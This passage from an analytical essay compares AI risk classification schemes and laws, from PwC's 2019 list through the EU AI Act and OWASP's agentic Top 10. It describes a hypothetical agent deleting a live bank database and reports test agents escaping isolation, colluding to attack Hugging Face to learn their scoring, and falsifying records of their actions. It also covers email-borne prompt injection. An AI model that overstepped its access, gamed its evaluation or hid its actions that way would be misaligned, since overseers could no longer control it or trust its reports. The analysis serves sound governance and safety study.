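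- **Excessive functionality:** its database tool can also delete records.
- **Excessive permissions:** its login works on every database the company has.
- **Excessive autonomy:** it can delete records without asking anyone.

The Excessive Agency entry has aged well, probably because a company can check all three causes without knowing why a model might fail. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* keeps the three causes and adds a malicious or compromised peer agent as a trigger. The risk rose to sixth place in that edition and to third in 2026, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

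Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) write in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the EU's legislators could not have considered the risks of agents, because highly capable agents came later. This is a little generous to the legislators, since both warnings were public when they reached their deal in December 2023, and hobbyists had already spent months with AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal by itself. Those early agents rarely finished anything useful, which may explain why few people outside security took much notice. NIST had less excuse for largely leaving agents out of its generative AI profile, which it published seven months after the EU deal.

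### One deleted database, six classifications

Suppose the bank gives an agent access to email, code and payments, and an employee tells it to tidy the supplier records. The agent finds two databases that look like copies of each other and deletes the one it takes to be out of date. That database was the live one, so the bank can't pay its suppliers for three days. Nobody attacked the bank, and the agent broke no explicit rule.

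Gardhouse and Oueslati recount that in December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than the AI. Both explanations can be true, and the choice between them affects how a company classifies the failure.

The table shows where the bank's deletion would go in five earlier schemes and in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025.

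| Scheme | Classification | What anyone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| PwC's six categories | Performance (an error) or control (too little human agency) | Nothing, since the list is only advice |
| EU AI Act tiers | Probably not high-risk, because keeping supplier records isn't in Annex III | The agent's provider must make sure suppliers know they are emailing a machine |
| NIST AI 600-1 | No close match; perhaps human-AI configuration, if staff trusted the agent too much | Nothing, since the profile is voluntary |
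| 10²⁵ FLOP line | Depends on the model inside the agent | Above the line, the model's developer must assess systemic risks; the bank has no duties |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Perhaps long-range autonomy, a research category | Nothing, since research categories don't trigger safeguards |
| OWASP's agentic list | Tool misuse, and perhaps privilege abuse | Nothing by law; OWASP recommends limits on access and confirmation before deletions |

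Under PwC's categories, the bank's risk manager could file the deletion under either performance or control, and the choice affects the fix. Filing it under performance will probably lead the bank to look for a more accurate agent, while filing it under control would lead the bank to have a person approve deletions. Approval is the better fix, because even a very accurate agent will eventually misidentify the live copy.

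The AI Act's classification of general-purpose systems is not fully settled. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the documents also show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

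The bank's agent might therefore be high-risk because it could also screen CVs. From December 2027, its provider would have to design it so that people could oversee it and stop it, which might well have saved the database. But the bank would have this protection only because of what the provider had written about uses such as hiring, not because the agent can delete a database.

Other laws apply more directly. In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Adam Leon Smith lists eight other sets of EU rules that an agent can trigger. The two relevant here are DORA, the digital resilience law for the financial sector, which requires the bank to report major IT incidents, and GDPR, the data protection law, which applies if the lost records included personal data, such as the home addresses of self-employed suppliers. Both duties depend on what happened to the data, so they would be the same if an employee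 had deleted the database.

The compute line is even less relevant to the bank's problem. An agent built on DeepSeek's R1, which is below the line, could delete the same database as one built on a model far above it. Developers of models above the line must report serious incidents with a causal link to their model. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link is hard to establish for agents, because the model, the tools and the deployment settings may all have contributed.

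OpenAI's framework is also of little use to the bank, but that is hardly a fault, because OpenAI designed it for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

OWASP's list is the only one of the six with an entry that describes what happened. That entry, tool misuse, covers cases where an agent uses legitimate access unsafely, for example to delete valuable data. The bank could have followed OWASP's recommendations with little effort by giving the agent a login that couldn't delete anything, but the recommendations are voluntary. The two classifications with legal force, both from the AI Act, hardly apply to the deletion.

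### Whether the AI Act fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are "AI systems" under the Act. They argue that its duties fit agents badly because the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role.

The first two work reasonably well for a CV screener, which does much the same job wherever a company installs it. But an agent's capabilities depend on the tools and permissions that its user adds later. Gardhouse and colleagues illustrate the difference with an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office. Claude lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better there. When the *Wall Street Journal* installed the same system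 in its own office, however, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5, so a test in Anthropic's office would have been a poor guide to how it performed at the newspaper.

The third assumption is that model developers, system providers and deployers (the Act's term for organisations that use the systems) can divide the work of managing risk. Deployers have the lightest duties, although they decide what an agent can access. The provider of a high-risk agent must design it for human oversight and may specify measures for the deployer to carry out, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer has no clear duty to do so. The companies that make an agent's tools often fall outside all three roles, so their obligations come mainly from contracts with their customers.

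Some of the high-risk requirements are also hard to apply to an agent's work. The accuracy requirement depends on answers being either right or wrong, but if an agent allocates scarce housing assistance, people can reasonably disagree about which allocation is correct. An overseer must be able to stop the system "in a safe state", but stopping the bank's agent after it has deleted the database or sent a payment to the wrong company doesn't recover the data or the money.

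Smith, who with eight co-authors wrote a working paper on agents, is more confident in the Act. He argues that legislators deliberately left out a definition of "agent" because they meant to regulate systems regardless of how people build them. The Act's definition of an AI system already mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and an agent meets every part of it. In his view, the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does. One that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties, even if both run on the same model.

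The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Smith also concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways their providers can't trace. An agent that picks from a documented set of tools is acceptable if the provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. But if it combines tools in new ways, or carries changes in its memory from one session to the next, the provider may not be able to show that it is still the system that passed the assessment. Smith calls this the legal position "now", although the high-risk duties haven't started yet.

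Smith is right about what the Act covers, but the deleted database supports Gardhouse and colleagues' view of how well it fits agents. Smith advises providers to list every action an agent can take before they classify it. For the agent that deleted the database, the list would include "can delete live databases", but no tier of the Act depends on that ability. The Commission can't fix this by adding a use to Annex III, because deleting things is an ability rather than a use and belongs to none of the annex's eight areas.

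As a quicker remedy, Gardhouse and Oueslati suggest covering agents in the technical standards for high-risk systems. This would help with oversight and accuracy, but only for agents already in the high-risk tier.

In February 2026, according to Smith, Spain's data protection authority published guidance that includes a simpler test, the "rule of 2". Without human oversight, an agent should not do all three of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take actions that affect individuals. The bank's agent reads strangers' emails, can see payment details and can pay people, so it would need human oversight regardless of what its provider had declared. The rule is crude, but the bank could apply it before the agent did any damage.

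### Schemes written for agents

More than 100 people contributed to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, according to OWASP. It lists these risks:

| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions in an email change what the agent is trying to do |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker acts through an agent that has more access than the attacker does |
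| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or agent turns out to be malicious |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An agent accepts a forged message from another agent |
| Cascading failures | One agent's error spreads through others that rely on it |
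| Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves a harmful action because the agent seems reliable |
| Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose while appearing to work normally |

The last entry resembles PwC's "rogue AI", but OWASP describes the behaviour and recommends specific controls, such as activity logs and a way to cut off the agent's access. Most of the list is about attackers, as one would expect from a security organisation, and it offers little help with problems such as an agent treating job applicants unfairly.

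*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, ranks agents by how much the user still does. Each of the five levels takes its name from the user's role:

1. **Operator:** the user directs everything, and the agent acts on command.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
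4. **Approver:** the agent asks only in specified risky situations.
5. **Observer:** the user can only watch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability, so a developer can run a very capable model at the first level. This makes the scale less likely than a compute threshold to go out of date as models improve. But an agent's actual level also depends on how people behave. An employee who gets 200 approval requests a day will probably stop reading them, and an agent classified at the fourth level will then be close to the fifth in practice.

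Liu and colleagues combine these levels with twelve other scores, including how many systems an agent can reach, how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo its actions. Each score runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high). An agent is high-risk if any score is 3 or if it runs at the fifth level of autonomy. It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2, or if its average is at least 1.5. But an average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one score is above 1, so the averages never change the result. Apart from the adjustments for autonomy, the tier is simply the highest score:

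tier = max(d₁, d₂, …, d₁₂)

This prevents low scores on other measures from hiding a dangerous permission, as they could in an average. The bank's agent would be high-risk as soon as it had full authority to make payments. But long-term memory also scores 3, so an assistant that only remembers someone's favourite recipes would be in the top tier too. A company that uses many agents could find most of them in that tier and would need another way to decide which to check first.

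*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sorts agents by the actions their tools allow, such as carrying out business transactions, running code, and managing files and data. It calls these actions "capabilities", whereas AI companies' capability thresholds are about a model's skill. The scheme is based on actions rather than individual tools because new tools appear constantly and many do the same thing, so a list of tools would soon be out of date.

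Khoo and colleagues then describe each risk by its source, the way it fails and the resulting harm. For the deleted database, the source is the agent's ability to manage files and data, the failure is the agent's own, and the harm is lost data. If a malicious email had prompted the deletion, only the type of failure would change, to outside manipulation. This description is much more precise than "performance" or "control", and the bank can see from it which permission to remove.

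Singapore's media and technology regulator also published a voluntary national framework for agents in January 2026. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's powers in advance, decide where a person must approve its actions, apply technical controls and train the people who use it. Like the US bank examiners' framework, Singapore's ties the amount of control to the agent's authority.

These schemes mostly classify one agent, or one company's system of agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues sort what can go wrong between agents, which may belong to different people, into three failure modes. In **miscoordination**, agents have compatible goals but still get in each other's way. **Conflict** occurs when their goals differ, and **collusion** when they cooperate against somebody else's interests. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research finding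 that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of trust and commitment, emergent agency, and security weaknesses specific to groups. Emergent agency means a group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. In early 2025 this might have seemed the most speculative of the seven.

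### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on separate hacking tasks, intending to keep the agents isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 of these later joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that tried to cheat had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

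Several older categories fit parts of this. The motive falls under reward hacking, from the 2016 list of accident problems. Some agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. This behavior belongs under OpenAI's research category "undermining safeguards".

The EU Code's "loss of control" describes the attack on Hugging Face better than OpenAI's cybersecurity category does. The cybersecurity category fits the skills involved, but nobody had asked the agents to attack, so this was not the usual case of a criminal misusing a model. In Hammond and colleagues' terms, the attack was collusion, with a good deal of emergent agency. METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others,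 and one acted as coordinator, assigning work to many other agents.

The legal tiers fit less well. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack was mainly carried out by an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The AI Act's duties mostly depend on a company putting a system or model on the market, so an internal test can fall outside them even when it damages another company. California's SB 53 does cover internal use, but the attack fell far short of its definition of a catastrophe.

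METR's account is the best independent one, but it has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Some of the activity of the agents they were investigating was missing from the data. The totals are therefore approximate, and the motive is an interpretation of what those agents wrote while they worked. But the evidence that the agents cooperated is strong, because the investigators had their messages.

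The attack is also a problem for schemes that classify groups by their members. Under Liu and colleagues' rules, a group of agents gets the tier of its riskiest member. This is better than averaging the members' tiers, but it assumes that a group can't be more dangerous than its riskiest member.

### What group experiments found

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of safe agents is also safe. They asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

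It couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and teams mostly made worse choices for patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of single agents. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

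Better models do not always make worse teams. In the second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted either task's result by testing single agents, or by testing teams only on the other task.

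Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program, so they were less likely to test all of it, notice that it missed patients and fix the problem. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The same explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

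Ordinary remedies such as peer review and a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down the safety requirements. A classification scheme could easily include a question about who is responsible for the combined result. The experiments used only Claude models and forced a choice between two goals, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to other work.

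In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people and may have no manager. In four simulated settings, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while the team achieved 30% when its agents could message one another and 7% when they couldn't.

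Larger teams often did worse because many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some other models were too active and often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission. Neither problem would show up in a test of one agent with one user.

In a simulated clinic where agents booked urgent appointments, teams of separate agents did nearly as well as the coordinator with three of the five models when each patient gave all the facts in one call. With Opus 5, agents that couldn't message one another but still had shared notes booked more patients successfully than agents that could. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from about 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

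The remedies differed by setting. When agents arranged group meals and trips, they often placed the order before reading a message about what somebody needed. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the Opus 5 teams' failed attempts, compared with about 46% when the researchers simply reran them. A label such as "miscoordination" is therefore useful for reporting a failure but doesn't identify its cause.

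*Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams* both compare groups with single agents, but groups and single agents differ in many ways. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping more cleanly. In one experiment, the researchers gave groups of nine agents up to eight jobs and included a number in each agent's prompt. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Across all the groups, the two arrangements used exactly the same prompts.

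With the model Sol, the agents requested one of the resources almost equally often in both arrangements, 160 and 158 times out of 216. But nine groups whose agents had different numbers completed all eight jobs, and no group whose agents shared a number did. Testing the prompts one at a time would not have revealed this difference.

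## Which categories lasted, by count

*The AI risk repository* reports that only about five (7%) of the 74 documents in the MIT AI Risk Repository cover failures between agents. Counts like this let people compare dozens of schemes at once and find what most leave out, but they are less useful for judging which risks matter.

### How the MIT repository grew

A team from MIT and the University of Queensland started the repository in 2024 with a systematic review, in which researchers set their search rules in advance. Their searches for documents that classify AI risks across many industries returned 17,288 records. Software used the reviewers' earlier choices to rank the most promising records first, so the reviewers could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

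The team copied each risk into a database in its original wording, which gave 777 entries. They began with the six areas in a 2022 version of Weidinger and colleagues' list of harms from language models as headings. Several of the first 100 risks didn't fit, such as attacks on AI systems and races between developers, so the team added a seventh area and some new headings. After coding all 777, they split one heading in two to separate systems with the wrong goals from systems with dangerous abilities.

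The first public version, from August 2024, had 23 of these narrower headings, or subdomains. The team added a 24th, for multi-agent risks, in 2025. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) lists three rounds of additions, which brought in 31 more documents by December 2025. The total is now 1,725 risks.

The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains (33%), and the broadest covers 20 (83%). In the 2024 version, which had 23 subdomains, the average was 34% and the broadest document covered about 70%. New frameworks have therefore not become much more complete on average, even though a longer list of known risks was available.

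More than 75% of the documents cover some part of AI safety and system failures, and more than 75% cover some part of social, economic and environmental harm. But each of these areas contains six subdomains, so a document that mentions only the electricity use of data centres counts as covering the second. Individual subdomains can have far less coverage, and only two documents (3%) discuss the welfare of AI systems.

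These shares don't show how well the categories of the 2010s lasted. All but five of the 74 documents came out after 2020, and PwC's list isn't among them. Many of the documents also borrow from one another. The repository includes three related papers by Weidinger and colleagues and two versions of MLCommons' hazard list, so a category in both versions counts twice.

Changes in coverage between versions may partly reflect who recommended which documents, because the 31 newer ones came from recommendations rather than a fresh search. Only one reviewer coded each risk, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other people would choose the same headings.

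### What laws and policies cover

Three studies from 2026 measured coverage of AI risks in laws, standards and company policies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched the eight public categories of the Eticas taxonomy to 18 outside frameworks. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) scored 21 laws, policies and declarations on 29 risks. In the largest study, researchers from MIT and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used a language model to rate about 1,000 documents from the AGORA database against MIT's 24 subdomains. CSET announced that study in April in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

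Familiar risks received the most coverage in the AGORA ratings. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists the five subdomains covered by the most documents as attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. The five least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

The Eticas crosswalk has a similar pattern. Bias, privacy and transparency each have a close match in 12 of the 18 frameworks. Security has 11, reliability 9, governance 8, agentic AI 5 and environmental impact 4. One closely matching subcategory is enough to count as a match, so a framework can be counted under "bias" even if it covers only a small part of it.

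The choice of frameworks affects these numbers. Four of the 18 are technical standards from the engineering association IEEE, each on a single subject such as privacy or algorithmic bias, so they cannot match most of the categories. Without them, bias has 11 matches out of 14, and agentic AI has five out of 14. Three of those five are with frameworks written for agents, so the match rate for agentic AI among general frameworks is lower.

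The count of five is uncertain. In their table, Galdon Clavell and colleagues record a close agentic match for AIR 2024, the taxonomy built from company and government policies. But in their text they name only four frameworks with direct coverage, leave out AIR 2024, and say that all four date from 2025 or later. They also record no agentic match for the MIT repository. That is hard to justify, because Eticas's sub-group for multi-agent problems and MIT's multi-agent subdomain both cover failures that spread from one agent to another.

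Depending on how one resolves these two cases, the right number is between four and six, far below 12. Eticas has a commercial interest in finding gaps, but MIT's researchers, who don't sell audits, also found little coverage of multi-agent risks.

A crosswalk also can't show a risk that Eticas left out, because that risk has no row. To look for such gaps, Galdon Clavell and colleagues compared their taxonomy with the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile. They found that it covered seven directly and four partially, but did not cover intellectual property. They reported this gap instead of claiming a weak match, which makes the rest of the comparison more believable.

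Franklin scored how fully each document addressed a risk, which is a stricter test than checking for a matching category. A document scored 0 if it ignored the risk, 1 if it only mentioned it, 2 if it included specific provisions and 3 if it backed them with enforcement. The 609 scores averaged 0.64. Of the eight broad categories, alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks the lowest, at 0.30.

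Franklin's explanation is that institutions deal first with the risks they already have tools for. AI companies know how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, but reducing the harm from job losses would take labour ministries, schools and welfare systems. This seems right, and it would also explain why privacy and security score well in the AGORA ratings. But the high score for alignment and control is probably largely due to the choice of documents. The safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind each averaged 2.3 in that category, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act.

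The overall average sounds worse than it is, because few documents are meant to cover every risk. A law that fully enforced rules on six of the 29 risks and ignored the rest would average only 0.62. The lack of enforcement is more serious. When Franklin grouped the scores by category, only 2% of the results reached 3, the score for full enforcement.

Franklin's figures also contradict each other. According to the post, no company policy scored 3 on any individual risk, but a policy whose scores never exceed 2 can't average 2.3. Franklin published the scores and supporting excerpts, so other people can check them, but until someone does, small differences between documents don't mean much.

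The AGORA study covered many more documents, but most are in English and come from the US federal government, and many are proposals that may never become law. The language model also tended to overstate coverage when a document used governance vocabulary, so the second-place ranking of "governance failure" is doubtful. The low ranking of multi-agent risks is more credible, since a model that overstates coverage would be unlikely to miss many documents that discuss them.

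All these results depend on the headings the researchers chose. Franklin found that neither autonomous agents nor international coordination in an AI emergency fit any of the 29 risks. MIT's taxonomy has a subdomain for groups of agents but none for a single agent that misuses its access. The hypothetical bank's deleted supplier database would probably go under "lack of capability or robustness", one of the best-covered subdomains in AGORA. A reader who saw only the count might conclude that governments had dealt with the problem, but many of the AGORA documents in that subdomain may be about ordinary errors.

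### Coverage, reported harm and expert opinion

Incident reports can be used to check whether frameworks cover the harms people actually suffer. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts reported incidents under the same headings as the repository. Some classifications start from incidents instead of theory. The December 2025 update to the repository added one that Li and colleagues built from 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI, and another from the research organisation MITRE that drew on 135 chatbot incidents.

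An incident shows that a harm is real, but people report only what they notice and connect to AI. The victim of a voice-cloning fraud can see that money is missing, while a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never learn why. Counts also give very different events equal weight, because the attack on Hugging Face and a single offensive chatbot answer could each count as one incident.

Informed opinion is almost the only evidence about harms that haven't happened yet. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about MIT's 24 risks. The survey had three rounds, from September to November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's anonymous answers and reasons and could change their own answers.

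For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks and once assuming that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones.

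The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no new measures are taken. They rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information as the most severe. These five had average scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little.

With practical measures, the experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. The estimate for competition fell from about 17% to 7%. The experts therefore seem to think some measures would slow a race, though Saeri and colleagues did not ask which ones.

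These percentages could easily be too high. The experts may have been more worried than other specialists, since some of them volunteered and they rated only risks they already worked on. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far worse event in which 800 million people die. The definition of catastrophe also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths. The loss is much easier to imagine, so the 12% for environmental harm may mostly reflect the risk of financial loss.

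The experts' general concerns differed from their severity ratings. When each expert chose three risks from the whole list, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks and 24% included concentration of power. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by severity. Either specialists in overreliance know that it is less dangerous than it looks, or the severity scale doesn't measure what worries people about it.

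Coverage, reported harm and expert opinion disagree most clearly about these risks:

| Risk | Coverage in frameworks and laws | Reported harm | Expert opinion in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Among the highest | Already common | Not among the five most severe |
| Concentration of power | Among the lowest in AGORA | Gradual, so it rarely appears as an incident | Among the five most severe; 18% chance of catastrophe |
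| Environmental harm | Among the lowest in AGORA and the Eticas crosswalk | Gradual, like concentration of power | 12% chance of catastrophe even with new measures |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% of MIT's documents; among the lowest in AGORA | Few known cases, but a serious one in July 2026 | Not among the five most severe |

High coverage of privacy is defensible even though experts rate other risks as more severe. A harm that affects many people every day deserves rules even if it will never cause a catastrophe. The low coverage of concentrated power is harder to defend. Incident reports are unlikely to correct it, since a company can gain control of a market without causing any event that a victim could report.

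The experts had less evidence about multi-agent risks than people do now. They finished the survey eight months before the attack on Hugging Face and a year before the experiments in which teams of agents did worse than single agents. MIT's team wrote the headings for the survey, the repository and the AGORA study, so none of the three will show if the taxonomy is missing a risk.

### What became of PwC's 2019 categories

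Following individual entries is more useful than counting frameworks for finding out which categories lasted. The table matches each of the 17 entries in PwC's original web list to the closest of MIT's current subdomains. The matches are judgements, and a few entries could reasonably go elsewhere.

| PwC's entry | Closest MIT subdomain in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Compromise of privacy | Kept, with a broader meaning |
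| Concentration of power | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Kept |
| Opaqueness | Lack of transparency or interpretability | Renamed |
| Job displacement | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | Renamed and broadened |
| Bias | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | Split |
| Errors | Lack of capability or robustness; false or misleading information | Split |
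| Unstable performance | Lack of capability or robustness | Merged with some errors |
| Cyber intrusion; adversarial attacks; open-source software | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Merged |
| Autonomous weapons | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Merged |
| "Intelligence divide" | Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | Merged |
| AI going "rogue"; inability to control malevolent AI; misaligned values | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Named then, tested only recently |
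| Lack of a feedback process | None | Dropped |
| Liability | None | Dropped |

Fifteen of the 17 entries still have a place. The other two, a missing feedback process and liability, were unlike the rest. The first is a weakness in how a company manages AI rather than a harm, and the second is a cost to the company itself.

This result is in one sense better than it looks, because PwC wrote for companies whose AI did little more than score and sort. But MIT's headings are so broad that almost any reasonable entry would fit under one of them. The match is much worse in the other direction, since 13 of MIT's 24 subdomains have no clear counterpart in PwC's list. The missing subdomains include toxic content, fraud, overreliance, environmental harm and multi-agent risks, as well as dangerous capabilities and competition, which experts considered two of the five most severe risks. PwC's 2021 revision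 filled some of these gaps, including manipulation and surveillance.

Existing law probably kept some of the entries on the lists. Countries had laws on discrimination and privacy long before companies wrote AI risk lists, so a list that omitted those risks would have been of little use to a compliance department. MIT's researchers similarly suggest that AGORA's coverage of a risk may depend on how directly it fits established legal concepts.

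The law kept the word "privacy" in use while its meaning changed. Eticas now distinguishes four ways a model can leak sensitive information: revealing data that someone typed in, repeating training data, mixing up different customers' data, and disclosing its hidden instructions. A program that returned only a credit score could do almost none of this. Other people use "privacy" to mean freedom from government surveillance, which MIT puts under a separate heading. Bias has changed less. An auditor can still compare how often a hiring program rejects men and women, though testing a writing assistant for stereotypes requires a different method.

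The adversarial attacks category lasted mainly because PwC's description names a method of attack. That description covers a web page with hidden instructions for an agent as well as it covered an altered stop sign in 2019.

The "errors" category lasted because it is vague. It covers a wrong credit score, an invented quotation and a deleted database, so no new technology could make it obsolete. But it doesn't help anyone choose a test. The same is true of "rogue" AI and misaligned values, which are broad enough to fit all the tests developers now run for reward hacking, sabotage and attempts to evade monitoring.

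A category can also last in the lists without having much effect. Eticas has demonstrated its whole procedure, from test to grade, only on parts of privacy and bias, two subjects the law already covered extensively. PwC's "concentration of power in one or a few companies" is clear and still means what it did in 2019, and experts now rank it among the most severe risks. But few documents in AGORA cover it, and a developer can't test for it before releasing a model, just as it can't test for effects on wages.

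## What makes a classification last

A risk category may last because it still describes something useful, or because replacing it would be too much trouble. California and New York probably kept the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for the second reason. DeepSeek's R1 had already shown that a model could perform well with far less compute, but the number was familiar and nobody had agreed on a better one.

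Legal scholars and sociologists have studied both kinds of survival for decades, mostly in fields other than AI.

### How rules go out of date

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) found the same four problems in laws on railways, computers and in vitro fertilisation. A new technology may need a rule of its own. Existing rules may be unclear about it, cover too much or too little, or depend on a fact that is no longer true.

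She illustrates poor coverage with a ban on vehicles in a park. If someone invented a silent car that bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit, the ban would keep it out for no good reason, while a noisy hover car could legally fly over the park. The EU's compute threshold is likewise too broad in some cases and too narrow in others.

New technology can also make a term ambiguous by separating things that used to go together. Before IVF, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards they could be different women, so a law that gave custody to the "mother" no longer had a clear meaning. Something similar happened to OpenAI's "model autonomy" category, which turned out to cover several abilities that a model could have separately.

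Sometimes a rule becomes outdated because a new technology offers another way to achieve its aim. When Congress passed the Radio Act of 1927, stations could avoid interfering with each other only by using different frequencies. From the 1940s, engineers found ways for several transmitters to share a frequency. Bennett Moses doesn't blame the legislators, because a more technology-neutral law would not have worked in 1927. Lawmakers who chose training compute to classify models in 2023 were in a similar position, since they had few other figures to use before a model existed.

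### Broad rules last, precise rules decide

Bennett Moses shows the main trade-off with rules about car brakes. The last column below applies her example to AI agents.

| What the rule specifies | Rule for cars | Rule for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A technique | Every car must have anti-lock brakes | An agent built on a model above 10²⁵ FLOP must ask before deleting data |
| A result | Every car must stop within a set distance on a wet road | Any agent must ask before deleting data that nobody can restore |
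| An aim | Everyone must act to preserve human life | AI must not cause serious harm |

An inspector can check for anti-lock brakes in minutes, but a rule requiring them is out of date as soon as someone invents better brakes. The duty to preserve life will never go out of date, but it is too general for an engineer to design a car from. The stopping distance rule is a good compromise, though it would still unfairly fail a car that brakes poorly but avoids crashes in some other way. Similarly, the middle rule for agents would miss an agent that ruins a file by overwriting it.

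Bennett Moses recommends writing a law around "the highest level goal at which the law is operationally effective". Legislators can then leave the details to an agency with technical staff, which can usually update them faster than a legislature can.

Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, argues that laws should be abstract enough to last, but that people also need to know what the laws require. He suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and evaluating them periodically. The right mix depends partly on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. For AI, these considerations conflict, because rapid change favours abstract rules while a company about to spend a year building a product wants precise ones.

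The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the details to technical standards. This wording can last as capabilities change, but the standards bodies missed their deadlines, so companies had a rule they couldn't yet apply.

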